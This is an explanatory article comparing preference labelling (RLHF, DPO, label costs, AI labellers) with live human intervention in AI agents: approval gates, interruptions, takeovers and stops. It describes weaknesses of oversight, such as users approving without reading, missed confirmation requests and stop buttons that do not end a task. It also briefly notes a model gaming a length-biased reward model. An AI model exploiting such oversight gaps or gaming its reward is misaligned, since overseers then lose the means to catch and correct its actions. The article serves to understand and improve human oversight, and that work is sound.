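# Offline and online human feedback for generative AI: preference labelling compared with real-time intervention

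## What preference labelling and live intervention are

Generative AI systems write text and code, make images and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. People correct these systems in two ways. Preference labelling is offline feedback, given after a run is over. A person compares the system's outputs and records which one is better, and the developer later trains the system on many such records. Live intervention is online feedback, in which a person changes what the system does while it is running, for example by refusing an action or shutting the system down.

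Suppose an office manager asks an AI assistant with access to her email to send the year's salary file to Anna Berg in human resources. Her address book also lists Anna Bergman, who works for a supplier, and the assistant fills in Bergman's address. If the software pauses before sending and shows the manager the recipient and the attachment, and she reads the address, she can refuse and keep the file inside the company.

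With preference labelling alone, the message goes out. A worker hired by the developer may later compare the transcript of that session with another, in which the assistant asked which Anna the user meant, and mark the other one as better. Training on that label and thousands like it makes the assistant more likely to ask next time, but it doesn't retrieve the file already sent to Bergman.

Real systems make this mistake. OpenAI tested the model for Operator, an assistant that works in a web browser, without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, including an email sent to the wrong recipient. OpenAI's main remedy was to have Operator ask the user for live confirmation before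 it sent an email or completed a purchase, which OpenAI estimated cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. The risk falls that much only if users read what they are confirming.

### Models, agents and the two kinds of feedback

A model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A language model builds its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the probability of a whole output as

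$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Here x is the prompt, y the output, y_1 to y_T its tokens in order, and θ the model's weights. Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and the tokens already written. The symbol π stands for a policy, a rule that maps a situation to an output or action. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token.

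Human feedback can enter this formula in different places. Training on preference labels changes θ, and therefore every later output. A user who interrupts with "wrong Anna" adds words to the text that the model continues, but leaves θ unchanged. A user who stops an email from being sent prevents a finished output from taking effect, and need not change θ or the text.

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) defines an agent as a model that directs its own process and tool use. A chatbot answers and waits for the next message, whereas an agent plans a step, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs something from the user. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool, such as an email program, and supply details, such as the recipient and attachment. The model only writes the request. The software around it,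 called the harness, carries the request out, and a person can intervene before it does.

Live intervention would not be worth the effort for most tool calls. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had a model classify 998,481 tool calls made through its public API. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

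A preference label is a person's recorded judgement that one output is better than another, made after both exist. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose one, called them equally good, or declined to compare them. The database stored only the two clips and a pair of weights, with all the weight on the preferred clip or half on each for a tie. The researchers left out pairs that the person declined to compare. With a language model, people compare two answers or two transcripts instead of clips.

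Such judgements are quick to give but carry little information. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes this trade-off for all feedback that only grades an output. For example, the label on the salary email records that one transcript was better, but not that the address was wrong.

Live intervention is any human act that changes what a system does while it is running. It takes four forms:

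- An approval gate pauses the system before an action until a person allows or refuses it.
- In an interruption, a person halts or redirects a system that was running without a pause.
- In a takeover, a person performs the next steps in the system's place.
- A stop ends the run, and nothing resumes until someone starts it again.

OpenAI's guide for developers illustrates an approval gate with a tool that cancels a customer's order. The model can request the cancellation, but the run pauses until a person approves or rejects it. Operator had a takeover mode for usernames and passwords, in which, according to Futurism, the user typed them in.

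The forms overlap in practice, since the same permission prompt can lead to a stop or a redirection. When a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, answers a prompt with only "No", the agent's turn ends. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the user adds a comment, the model receives it as the reason for the refusal and continues working.

### Five points of comparison

| | Preference labelling | Live intervention |
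|---|---|---|
| When the person acts | After the outputs exist | While the system is running |
| What changes | The model's weights, once someone trains on the label | The present action or run |
| Who acts | Usually a labeller whom the developer hires | The user, or an operator on the user's behalf |
| Who benefits | Future users | The present user and anyone the action would affect |
| If nobody responds | The system carries on as before | A gate holds the action; without a gate, the action goes ahead |

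The timing determines the feedback delay, which is the time between an output and the moment when human feedback on it changes behaviour. The delay lasts at least until the next round of training for a preference label, but only seconds for a refused email. In their survey of systems in which people and agents work together, Zou and colleagues describe the consequence of late feedback as "No impact on completed task." The drawback of feedback during a task is that someone has to receive the notification in time and have the means to answer it.

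The distinction between changing the weights and changing the action is less firm than the table suggests, because an intervention leaves a record that a developer can train on. Robotics researchers routinely do this. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on teaching robots in the real world, describes one earlier system that stores the corrective movements from human takeovers as training data, and another that penalises whatever the robot was doing when a takeover began. The office manager's refusal would stop this email at once, and it could also make later ones less likely if the developer kept it and trained on it. Her refusal protects the file without any training, whereas a preference label has no effect until someone trains on it.

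Labellers and users also know different things. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then asked for hundreds or thousands of comparisons, which took three to five seconds each. A contractor can tell that an agent should have asked which Anna the user meant, but only the manager or someone in her office can tell that this Anna is the wrong one.

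The person who intervenes may not be the one who assigned the task. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) distinguish the person or institution that delegates a task from the operator who may approve actions or take over on their behalf. A model can also intervene in a person's place. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review, in which a model allows or blocks an agent's actions, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Models also replace people in preference labelling. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that a larger language model often supplies the labels.

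Preference labels and interventions also benefit different people. A preference label does nothing for the user whose session produced the transcript, but it can slightly improve the model for everyone who uses it afterwards. An intervention protects one user in one session, and often people who are not using the system. Zhu and Cai point out that sending a message changes the environment of other people, who may not have delegated the task and may have no control over the agent. The employees listed in the salary file did not delegate the task and cannot stop the agent, yet they have more to lose from the email than the manager does.

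A person's absence has different effects in preference labelling and live intervention, and the effect also varies between forms of live intervention. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) cover only methods in which the agent does not wait for feedback and the human need not be present continuously, and they regard this as key to making such training practical. If a labeller goes home early, the only effect is that the developer has fewer labels. If the manager leaves her desk, the email waits if it needs her approval, but is sent if she was only watching, ready to interrupt.

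OpenAI's Operator agent paused on certain sites, including email, whenever the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI kept the requirement that users watch the agent on such sites in a later update. Confirmation requests also protect users only when they appear. On 607 test tasks involving risky actions, Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that called for it. In the remaining cases, roughly one in twelve, the user's silence counted as permission.

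### "Offline" and "online" in the training literature

Researchers who train language models use "offline" and "online" within preference labelling to describe where the labelled outputs came from. In offline training, the developer uses a fixed dataset of pairs that people have already labelled. The usual example is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains a model directly on such pairs. In online training, the current version of the model generates the pairs. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the same distinction and classes the original form of reinforcement learning from human feedback as online.

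*Exploratory Preference Optimization* describes the online procedure as a loop. In each round, the current model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a person or another model labels one as better. The developer adds the pair to the dataset, trains an updated model on the whole dataset, and uses that model in the next round. The judge sees two finished responses, as in the offline version, and nobody changes a response while the model is producing it, so both versions are preference labelling.

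The choice still matters for training. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) explains that offline training can draw only on behaviour that the fixed dataset and the starting model cover. If no transcript in the dataset contains two people with similar names, no label can address the mix-up. Fresh outputs from the current model can fill such gaps, but *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) observes that the developer must then collect new data during training.

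The terms "off-policy" and "on-policy" add to the confusion. Zhao and colleagues call training "off-policy" when a model learns from examples that come from elsewhere, and "on-policy" when it learns from its own current outputs. They relate these terms to "offline" and "online" but keep the two pairs separate. In reinforcement learning generally, "offline" means that the dataset is fixed, and "online" means that the learner keeps interacting with its environment. Christiano and colleagues call their collection of comparisons "online" although the agent never waits for an answer, and Kaufmann and colleagues describe the methods they survey as both online and asynchronous. Zou and colleagues, who study people working alongside agents, use "online" for feedback given while the agent is performing the task, which is live intervention. A reader can tell what "online human feedback" means by checking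 whether the person could still have changed the output in question.

### From games to chatbots to agents

Researchers tried both ideas on game-playing agents in 2017. Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare one- to two-second clips of Atari games and simulated robots while the agent kept practising. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch every frame of an Atari game for four and a half hours, block moves that would lead to a catastrophe and substitute safe ones. They had to slow the games down to give the person time to react. They compared this role to that of safety drivers ready to take the wheel of a self-driving car.

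Preference labelling suited chatbots. It needed human judgements on only a small share of what a system did, and someone normally reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it, which serves as a check. That check was missing when a chatbot published its words directly. Saunders and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted thousands of offensive tweets before the company took it down, and argue that operators watching in real time could have prevented this. Agents removed the check from ordinary use as well, because a tool call can send an email before anyone has read it. Products then restored it by asking a person to approve actions first. In Claude Code's Manual mode, for example, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

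## How preference labels change a model

The standard way to train a model on preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer samples outputs from a model, shows them to labellers in pairs, and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people will choose. The developer then adjusts the original model until the reward model gives its outputs higher scores. Finally, the developer tests the adjusted model and releases it.

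### From pairs to scores

The developer starts with a set of prompts and has the model write at least two responses to each. The responses must differ, because the model can't learn a preference from identical ones. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) therefore drew each token from the model's five most probable candidates when gathering labels, but always used the most probable token when testing the trained model.

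Labellers then compare the responses, following pages of instructions about what counts as better. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, shows several of the screens they use. An early Anthropic screen had an eight-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no option for a tie. Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, allowed ties. Whatever the scale, almost every developer reduces each comparison to one chosen and one rejected response before training.

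The reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Asghari and colleagues built theirs from the language model itself, replacing the last layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces a score. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to people's choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

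Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and σ turns the difference between them into a probability. Suppose 100 labellers see the two transcripts about the salary file, and 73 prefer the one in which the assistant asked which Anna the user meant. This implies a gap between the scores of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. A gap of 0 corresponds to an even split, and a gap of 2 to a majority of 88%. Scores of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as scores of 1 and 0, because only the difference matters.

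Developers rarely collect 100 labels for one pair. They usually have one label for each of many pairs, and the reward model has to generalise from pairs that resemble each other. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) gives the usual training loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

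Here φ is the reward model's weights, x the prompt, y_w the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. The expectation is an average over the labelled pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the chosen response scores one point higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if the rejected response scores one point higher. With 73 labels favouring one response and 27 the other, the average loss is lowest when the majority's choice scores about one point higher. A wider gap would raise the loss on the 27 by more than it lowered the loss on the 73.

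### Optimising the policy

The developer now trains the language model, the policy, to write responses that score well without moving too far from where it started:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] \; - \; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, π_ref, and is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

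This problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that grows with its score:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to ask about the two Annas or to guess, and asking scores one point more. With β = 1, the trained model asks 73% of the time, which matches the share of labellers who preferred asking. With β = 0.5 it asks 88% of the time, and with β = 0.1 it asks in all but about one case in 22,000. A small β can therefore make the model almost always do what a moderate majority of labellers preferred, whether or not the majority was right.

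The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for responses like those it was trained on. Without it, training can produce responses that score well for bad reasons. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained a model against a reward model that favoured long answers, and its answers generally grew longer. They compensated by adjusting scores for length when choosing which version of the model to keep.

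Developers test the new model by comparing it with the old one. Asghari and colleagues had both models answer 1,000 prompts held out of training and measured how often the new model's answer won. In their basic version of RLHF, they also saved copies of the model during training and kept the one with the best win rate on a separate set of prompts, since further training doesn't always help. Tests can miss faults, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

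### Direct preference optimisation

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss for the language model itself:

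$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Training on this loss makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one than it was in the starting model. With β = 0.1, a 73% preference means the ratio of their probabilities is about 22,000 times higher than at the start. Small changes to each token's probability can produce this increase, because a response contains many tokens. For a 200-token chosen response, making each token about 5% more probable is enough.

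DPO removes the reward model and the stage in which the policy generates new responses for scoring. The developer still needs labels, tests and a release, so DPO saves computing and engineering work but none of the labellers' time. It also gives up two advantages of a separate reward model that Kaufmann and colleagues point out: a developer can evaluate it on its own and use it to learn from unlabelled outputs. Asghari and colleagues tried several methods without a reward model, and these did better than their basic RLHF but worse than their best method with a reward model.

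### What a label leaves out

The gap in the Bradley–Terry formula measures how consistently people choose one response over another, but the labels do not record how serious an error was. If every labeller notices a misspelt greeting, the version without it gets a large advantage. But the transcript that leaked the salary file receives only a small penalty if half of them overlook the second Anna. An eight-point scale would capture some of the difference in seriousness, but *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers often discard the size of the preference to make the data easier to train on.

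The label also doesn't identify the step that went wrong. A transcript's probability is a product over its tokens, so if two transcripts are identical up to the point where one assistant guesses and the other asks, the shared part cancels in the DPO loss, which then depends only on what follows. But two separate attempts at a task usually differ from the first few words, and training then lowers the probability of the rejected transcript's correct steps along with that of the wrong address. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) write in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that today's preference data has a fundamental flaw, because it contains both responses but ignores the actual difference between them.

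The transcript also leaves out consequences, so a labeller cannot see whether Bergman deleted the email or forwarded it. Asghari and colleagues list agents whose actions have delayed consequences as one of the extensions still to be worked out.

Labellers can give richer feedback by marking the wrong words or writing a critique, but according to Lambert such feedback is harder to collect and developers seldom use it extensively. The usual reward model compresses honesty, helpfulness, tone, format and length into one score, and training then strongly optimises the model for that score.

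### Fixed pairs and fresh outputs

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the preference pairs for standard DPO often come from an older version of the model or from a different model. As training changes the policy, its outputs resemble this fixed dataset less and less. Reward models have the same problem because they were also trained on earlier outputs.

The remedy is to label fresh outputs, either in repeated rounds or continuously. Asghari and colleagues compared both schedules with offline training, using a model with nine billion weights. In the offline version, the starting model produced all the responses. In the periodic version, the researchers trained a new model after every 25,600 labels and used it to produce the next pairs. In the online version, they updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels.

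The best version also selected which pairs to label. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using uncertainty about rewards as a continuing challenge for the theory. Asghari and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by adding 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which scored responses separately. For every prompt, they sampled 16 responses and picked the pair on which the scores disagreed most. For example, if a prompt asks for the sentiment of a sentence, a label comparing "Positive" with "Neutral" is more informative than one comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment.", which would reveal almost nothing.

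With fewer than 20,000 labels, this version matched offline training on 200,000. The study simulated human labellers' choices with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, and used the same reward model to judge the final models. Because the winning method combined fresh outputs with careful selection, freshness alone does not explain the tenfold reduction in labels. The researchers also projected a thousandfold reduction at one million labels by extrapolating from fitted curves.

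Lanchantin and colleagues isolated the effect of fresh responses more cleanly. They trained an eight-billion-weight Llama model with DPO and varied only how often they gave the latest weights to the copy that generated responses. A separate reward model chose the best and worst response to each prompt. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers, the starting model won 27.3% of comparisons. Offline training raised its win rate to 53.2%, while refreshing the copy at every update raised it to 83.1%. Refreshing it every ten updates was nearly as good, at 81.6%.

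The effect was smaller in mathematics, where a program checked the answers. Accuracy on 500 problems was 53.7% after offline training, 58.7% after fully online training, and 58.9% when the model generating the outputs was refreshed every 100 updates. Outputs therefore need to be recent but not from the latest version of the model, which leaves time to generate and judge them in batches.

Online DPO brings back some of what DPO removed by using fresh outputs during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the process: the current model writes several responses, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses become the next training pair. A person could judge the responses instead, but *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) warns that using a judge frequently during training can raise costs considerably. Its compromise is to generate one batch from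 the current model before training starts and mix it with older data.

An agent's output may be a long series of searches and tool calls, so new attempts cost more. *OffSeeker* (2026), a project to train research agents, avoided online training for this reason. Its developers ran a model on each task several times, paired the two best attempts with the two worst, and trained on about 21,000 such pairs with ordinary DPO. Fixed data is a reasonable choice when new attempts are expensive, even though a model learns more per label from fresh data.

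### What human labels cost

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI estimated that human preference labels cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, though some of the researchers labelled pairs without pay. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price at $1 to more than $10.

Time and wages account for much of the range in label costs. Liu and colleagues' labellers took ten seconds to five minutes per pair. The median advertised pay for AI training work was $50 an hour on December 5, 2026, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*. At that wage, a label costs between 14 cents and about $4, before any fees to the company that supplies the labellers.

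Experts cost more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters offering attorneys that rate, at which a five-minute comparison would cost $33. Rates also vary widely within a profession. In early December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* showed a median of $180 an hour for medicine and nursing roles on one platform and $37 on another.

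Crowd labellers, whom developers hire online for small tasks, are cheaper, but they can cost more than the advertised price. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports the cost of having crowdworkers interpret the word "they" in short texts, a simpler job than comparing responses. The nominal cost was $40.98 per 100 examples. After the researchers discarded the work of people who did not meet their standard, it was $93.33 per 100 usable examples, compared with $68.75 for local students. However, crowdworkers cost less per 100 correct answers, at $59.82 compared with $85.13 for the students. The comparison may not apply to difficult questions, because people without the relevant training cannot tell which response is better.

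Labels cost far more than the computing needed to learn from them. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) uses a 2021 estimate of $0.50 to $1 for one human-annotated example. In the paper's own fine-tuning run of a model with eight billion weights, a processor rented at $1.75 an hour processed 10,000 examples in about an hour, which comes to roughly $0.0002 each. Even at $0.50 per example, the annotation cost nearly 3,000 times as much as the computing. The largest models need much more computing than this one.

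According to Lambert, a typical contract for human data costs about $500,000, and the buyer discards much of the first batches while the two sides work out what they want. At $1 to $10 a label, that pays for 50,000 to 500,000 labels, including the discarded ones.

More labels do not necessarily produce a better model. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and used 26 million of them after checking and filtering. In an earlier test, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to their starting data brought almost no improvement. But a reward model with eight billion weights, trained on 290,000 carefully checked pairs, beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion.

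### AI labels as a substitute

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tested how well a language model can replace human labellers. They gave the model a text and two candidate responses, asked which was better, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2". Because the order of the candidates could affect the answer, they asked again with the order reversed and averaged the results.

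Lee and colleagues trained one policy on AI labels and another on human labels, then had people judge both. For summaries, people preferred the AI-labelled policy to the starting model 71% of the time and the human-labelled one 73% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. In a direct comparison, people preferred the two equally often. When the aim was to avoid harmful replies, people judged 88% of the AI-labelled policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-labelled one. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

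Recent prices are often lower still. Lambert puts an AI preference label at under one cent. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports paying 8.3 cents per human label for hate speech and about a tenth of a cent per GPT-5.2 label ($28 for almost 26,000 comments). The saving can disappear with the most expensive models. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates $0.36 per example for GPT-5.2 Pro, close to the £0.41 paid for three crowdworkers to annotate one sentence. A model running on the researchers' own machines would have cost at most a quarter of a cent per example.

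Cheap labels are useful only if they match what people want. Liu and colleagues checked several methods against preferences that people had verified under a strict protocol:

| Method | Agreement on objective questions | Agreement on subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human guidance and similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

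Liu and colleagues concentrated human effort on a small, well-checked set of preference pairs and used models to extend it to millions. Combining human and AI labelling gave the best results, and AI alone did worst, especially on matters of taste. The comparison somewhat favours the combination, because the people who made the reference labels could consult search engines and language models, provided they made the final judgement.

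### How long retraining takes

The feedback delay of a preference label is the sum of several waits. The developer first has to collect the transcript and select it for labelling. After that, each stage has its own pace:

| Stage | What takes the time | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Generating responses | 16 per prompt in the online method of Asghari and colleagues |
| Labelling | People reading and comparing | 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week from fewer than 20 people, in the work of Liu and colleagues |
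| Training | Computing | About an hour for 10,000 examples in *Balancing the Budget* |
| Testing | Running old and new models on unseen prompts | 1,000 prompts for Asghari and colleagues |
| Release | The developer's decision to replace the old model | Depends on the developer's schedule |

The second stage can easily be the longest when humans do the labelling. At the pace of Liu and colleagues' team, 20,000 labels take seven to ten weeks, and 200,000 take well over a year. Their whole labelling effort lasted about nine months. A method that needs a tenth of the labels saves money and could also cut the wait by months. A larger workforce also helps. The crowdworkers in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* finished each study, about 2,000 sentences with three annotations apiece, within two days.

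AI labels shorten the labelling stage further, but the developer still has to train, test and release the model.

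## How a person intervenes in a running system

A live intervention avoids the wait for retraining, but someone has to notice the problem in time and have a way to act on it. Approval gates, interruptions, takeovers and stops differ in what the person sees, what the agent does meanwhile and what happens if nobody responds.

### Approval gates

At an approval gate, the harness holds a tool call and shows it to a person before carrying it out. In Claude Code's Manual mode, for example, the user sees the command or file edit that the agent proposes.

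The simplest answers to an agent's request are yes and no. According to Anthropic's documentation, developers who build their own agents with its software can also let the user change the request before it runs, suggest an alternative or give the agent a new instruction. In the salary example, the office manager could replace Bergman's address with Berg's and let the agent send the email.

Users can often also approve similar actions in advance. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users of Codex, the company's programming agent, can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. This saves time, but later actions of that type then run without review. If the manager had approved all emails that morning, the salary file would have gone to Bergman without a prompt.

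The agent does nothing while it waits for a person's answer. In Anthropic's software, the pause can last indefinitely, and a developer can have the program save the session, exit, and resume once the answer arrives.

Some agents ask for feedback but don't always wait for it. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent could sometimes continue when the user did not respond, according to its entry in the AI Agent Index. OpenAI's newer cloud browser, which carries out web tasks on a remote computer, keeps working after the user leaves the conversation but pauses when it needs confirmation, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

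A gate can also cover a whole plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and proposes changes, but normally cannot edit anything until the user approves the plan. The user then chooses whether to approve each edit or leave the rest to the automated reviewer. Approving a plan takes fewer decisions than approving every action, but the person decides before the details exist. For example, a user might approve the sound plan "Email the salary file to Anna in human resources", and the assistant might then pick the wrong address. Google's browser agent, auto browse in Chrome, therefore uses both kinds of gate. The user reviews a plan before the task starts, and the agent aims to ask again before it sends messages, submits forms or changes the user's data, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

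### Interruptions

To interrupt an agent, a person has to be watching it. They may see its text and tool calls in a terminal, or its clicks in a browser tab. In Claude Code, pressing Esc stops the agent in the middle of a response or tool call. The agent keeps the work it has done so far, and the user can type a correction. Pressing Esc twice opens a menu for returning to an earlier point in the session, according to Anthropic's list of shortcuts. Going back can help with a bad edit but doesn't reverse actions such as sending an email.

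If the person does not interrupt, the agent carries on. Interruption is therefore the least demanding form of intervention for a user who trusts the agent, but it gives the weakest protection when the user has looked away. Google nevertheless calls monitoring the most important way to protect against risk when using auto browse, and recommends extra attention when the agent is signed in to sites with financial, legal or medical information.

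### Takeovers

In a takeover, the agent waits while the person does part of its work. A Chrome user can click "Take over task" on the tab where the agent is working, complete some steps and then click "Give back task". The agent may also request a takeover, for example to finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. When a website requires a sign-in, the task can stop until the user signs in. If a takeover is optional and the user doesn't take over, the agent continues.

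Taking over a task is harder than refusing an action. The manager only needs to recognise one wrong address to refuse the salary email, but to finish the task herself she needs to know which file the assistant chose, whether it changed anything in the file, and whether it has already written to anyone else. The assistant's screen may show only the last of many steps. When she hands the task back, the assistant has to work out what she changed.

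### Stops

A stop should end the run, but what a stop button ends depends on the product. Gemini Spark, a Google agent that handles longer tasks, can use auto browse as a tool. Clicking Stop in Chrome's side panel ends the browsing, but Spark may then continue the task in a remote browser, switch to another tool or abandon the task. To cancel the whole task, the user has to click the Stop button in Spark's text box. Closing the laptop may not stop the task either, because a task in the remote browser can continue without the laptop.

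An agent can also stop without anyone watching it or pressing a button. When it launched, OpenAI's cloud browser couldn't sign in to websites or make payments, so it ended the task if a site required either.

Stopping also leaves the work half done. If an agent has moved 300 of 500 customer records to a new database, stopping it prevents further mistakes but leaves the records split between two systems. Someone then has to finish the move or reverse it.

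### Whether a person can act in time

An intervention prevents harm only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{stop}} < T_{\text{harm}}$$

The left side is the time a person needs to notice that something is wrong, understand it and act, plus the time the system takes to halt. The right side is the time to harm, which runs from the first visible sign of the error to its irreversible effect.

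Suppose Bergman's address appears on the screen and the assistant sends the email two seconds later. The manager, who is watching, needs four seconds to notice the address, three to realise that Bergman works for a supplier and two to reach the stop button. The software then takes one second to halt, so the system stops 10 seconds after the address appears and eight seconds after the email is sent. Even if she noticed the address at once, the remaining steps would take six seconds, which is still too long to stop the email.

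An approval gate works here because it removes the deadline. The harness holds the email the assistant has prepared, and the two seconds begin only if the manager approves, so she can take 10 seconds or 10 minutes to refuse. She still has to read the address, though, and people often approve without reading. In an Anthropic experiment, testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

Monitoring works when harm comes slowly enough for a person to prevent it. If the email program held outgoing messages for 30 seconds, the time to harm would rise from two seconds to 32, and the manager, who needs 10 seconds to step in, could act in time. Software projects often allow even more time, because programmers keep earlier versions of their files. Claude Code has a mode that relies on this. The agent edits files in the project folder without asking, and the user reviews the changes afterwards.

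The noticing time grows quickly when a person has other things to do. If the manager glances at the screen once a minute, an error that appears at a random moment goes unseen for 30 seconds on average. Someone who watches ten agents in turn, for six seconds each, can miss an error on one of them for up to 54 seconds.

While an agent waits at a gate for approval, the conditions it is acting on can change. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that windows and other software can change while an agent is working, so even a short delay between checking something and acting on it can cause a failure. For example, if an agent asks to book a flight at $200 and the price rises to $260 before the user approves, the approval no longer matches the purchase. After a long wait, the software should check the price again and ask for new approval if it has changed.

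### Takeover times in automated driving

Researchers have measured takeovers most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves but sometimes need the driver. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people drive in a simulator and asked them to resume control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and at 70 miles an hour a car covers about 800 metres in the longer time. They were slower and less consistent when they had been doing another task.

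A person who takes over a running system may need time to bring it under control. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover to stabilise their steering. An agent's "Take over task" button has the same limitation, and Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

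The driving figures don't apply directly to software agents. A driver who looks up can see most of what matters through the windscreen, but a user who takes over from a programming agent may have to reconstruct an hour of commands and edits, which could take many minutes. Unlike a car at speed, though, most software agents can wait while the user catches up. In both settings, takeover times vary widely and increase when people have been doing something else. A designer who assumes that every user will respond as fast as the average one will leave many of them too little time.

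### What live supervision costs

Each approval takes a few seconds of a person's time and leaves the agent idle for at least as long. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of how OpenAI's staff use Codex. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted area that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. The other 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval. At 10 seconds each, those approvals would take two hours, and the agents would be waiting all that time even if someone began reviewing each request immediately. A request that arrives as the user leaves for an hour's lunch would add another hour of waiting.

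The number of agents one person can handle depends on how often each agent needs a decision and how long each decision takes. If every agent needs a 10-second decision once every five minutes, one person can handle at most 30 agents, and only if the person takes no breaks and requests never overlap. If the person also needs 50 seconds before each decision to recall what the agent was doing, the maximum falls to five.

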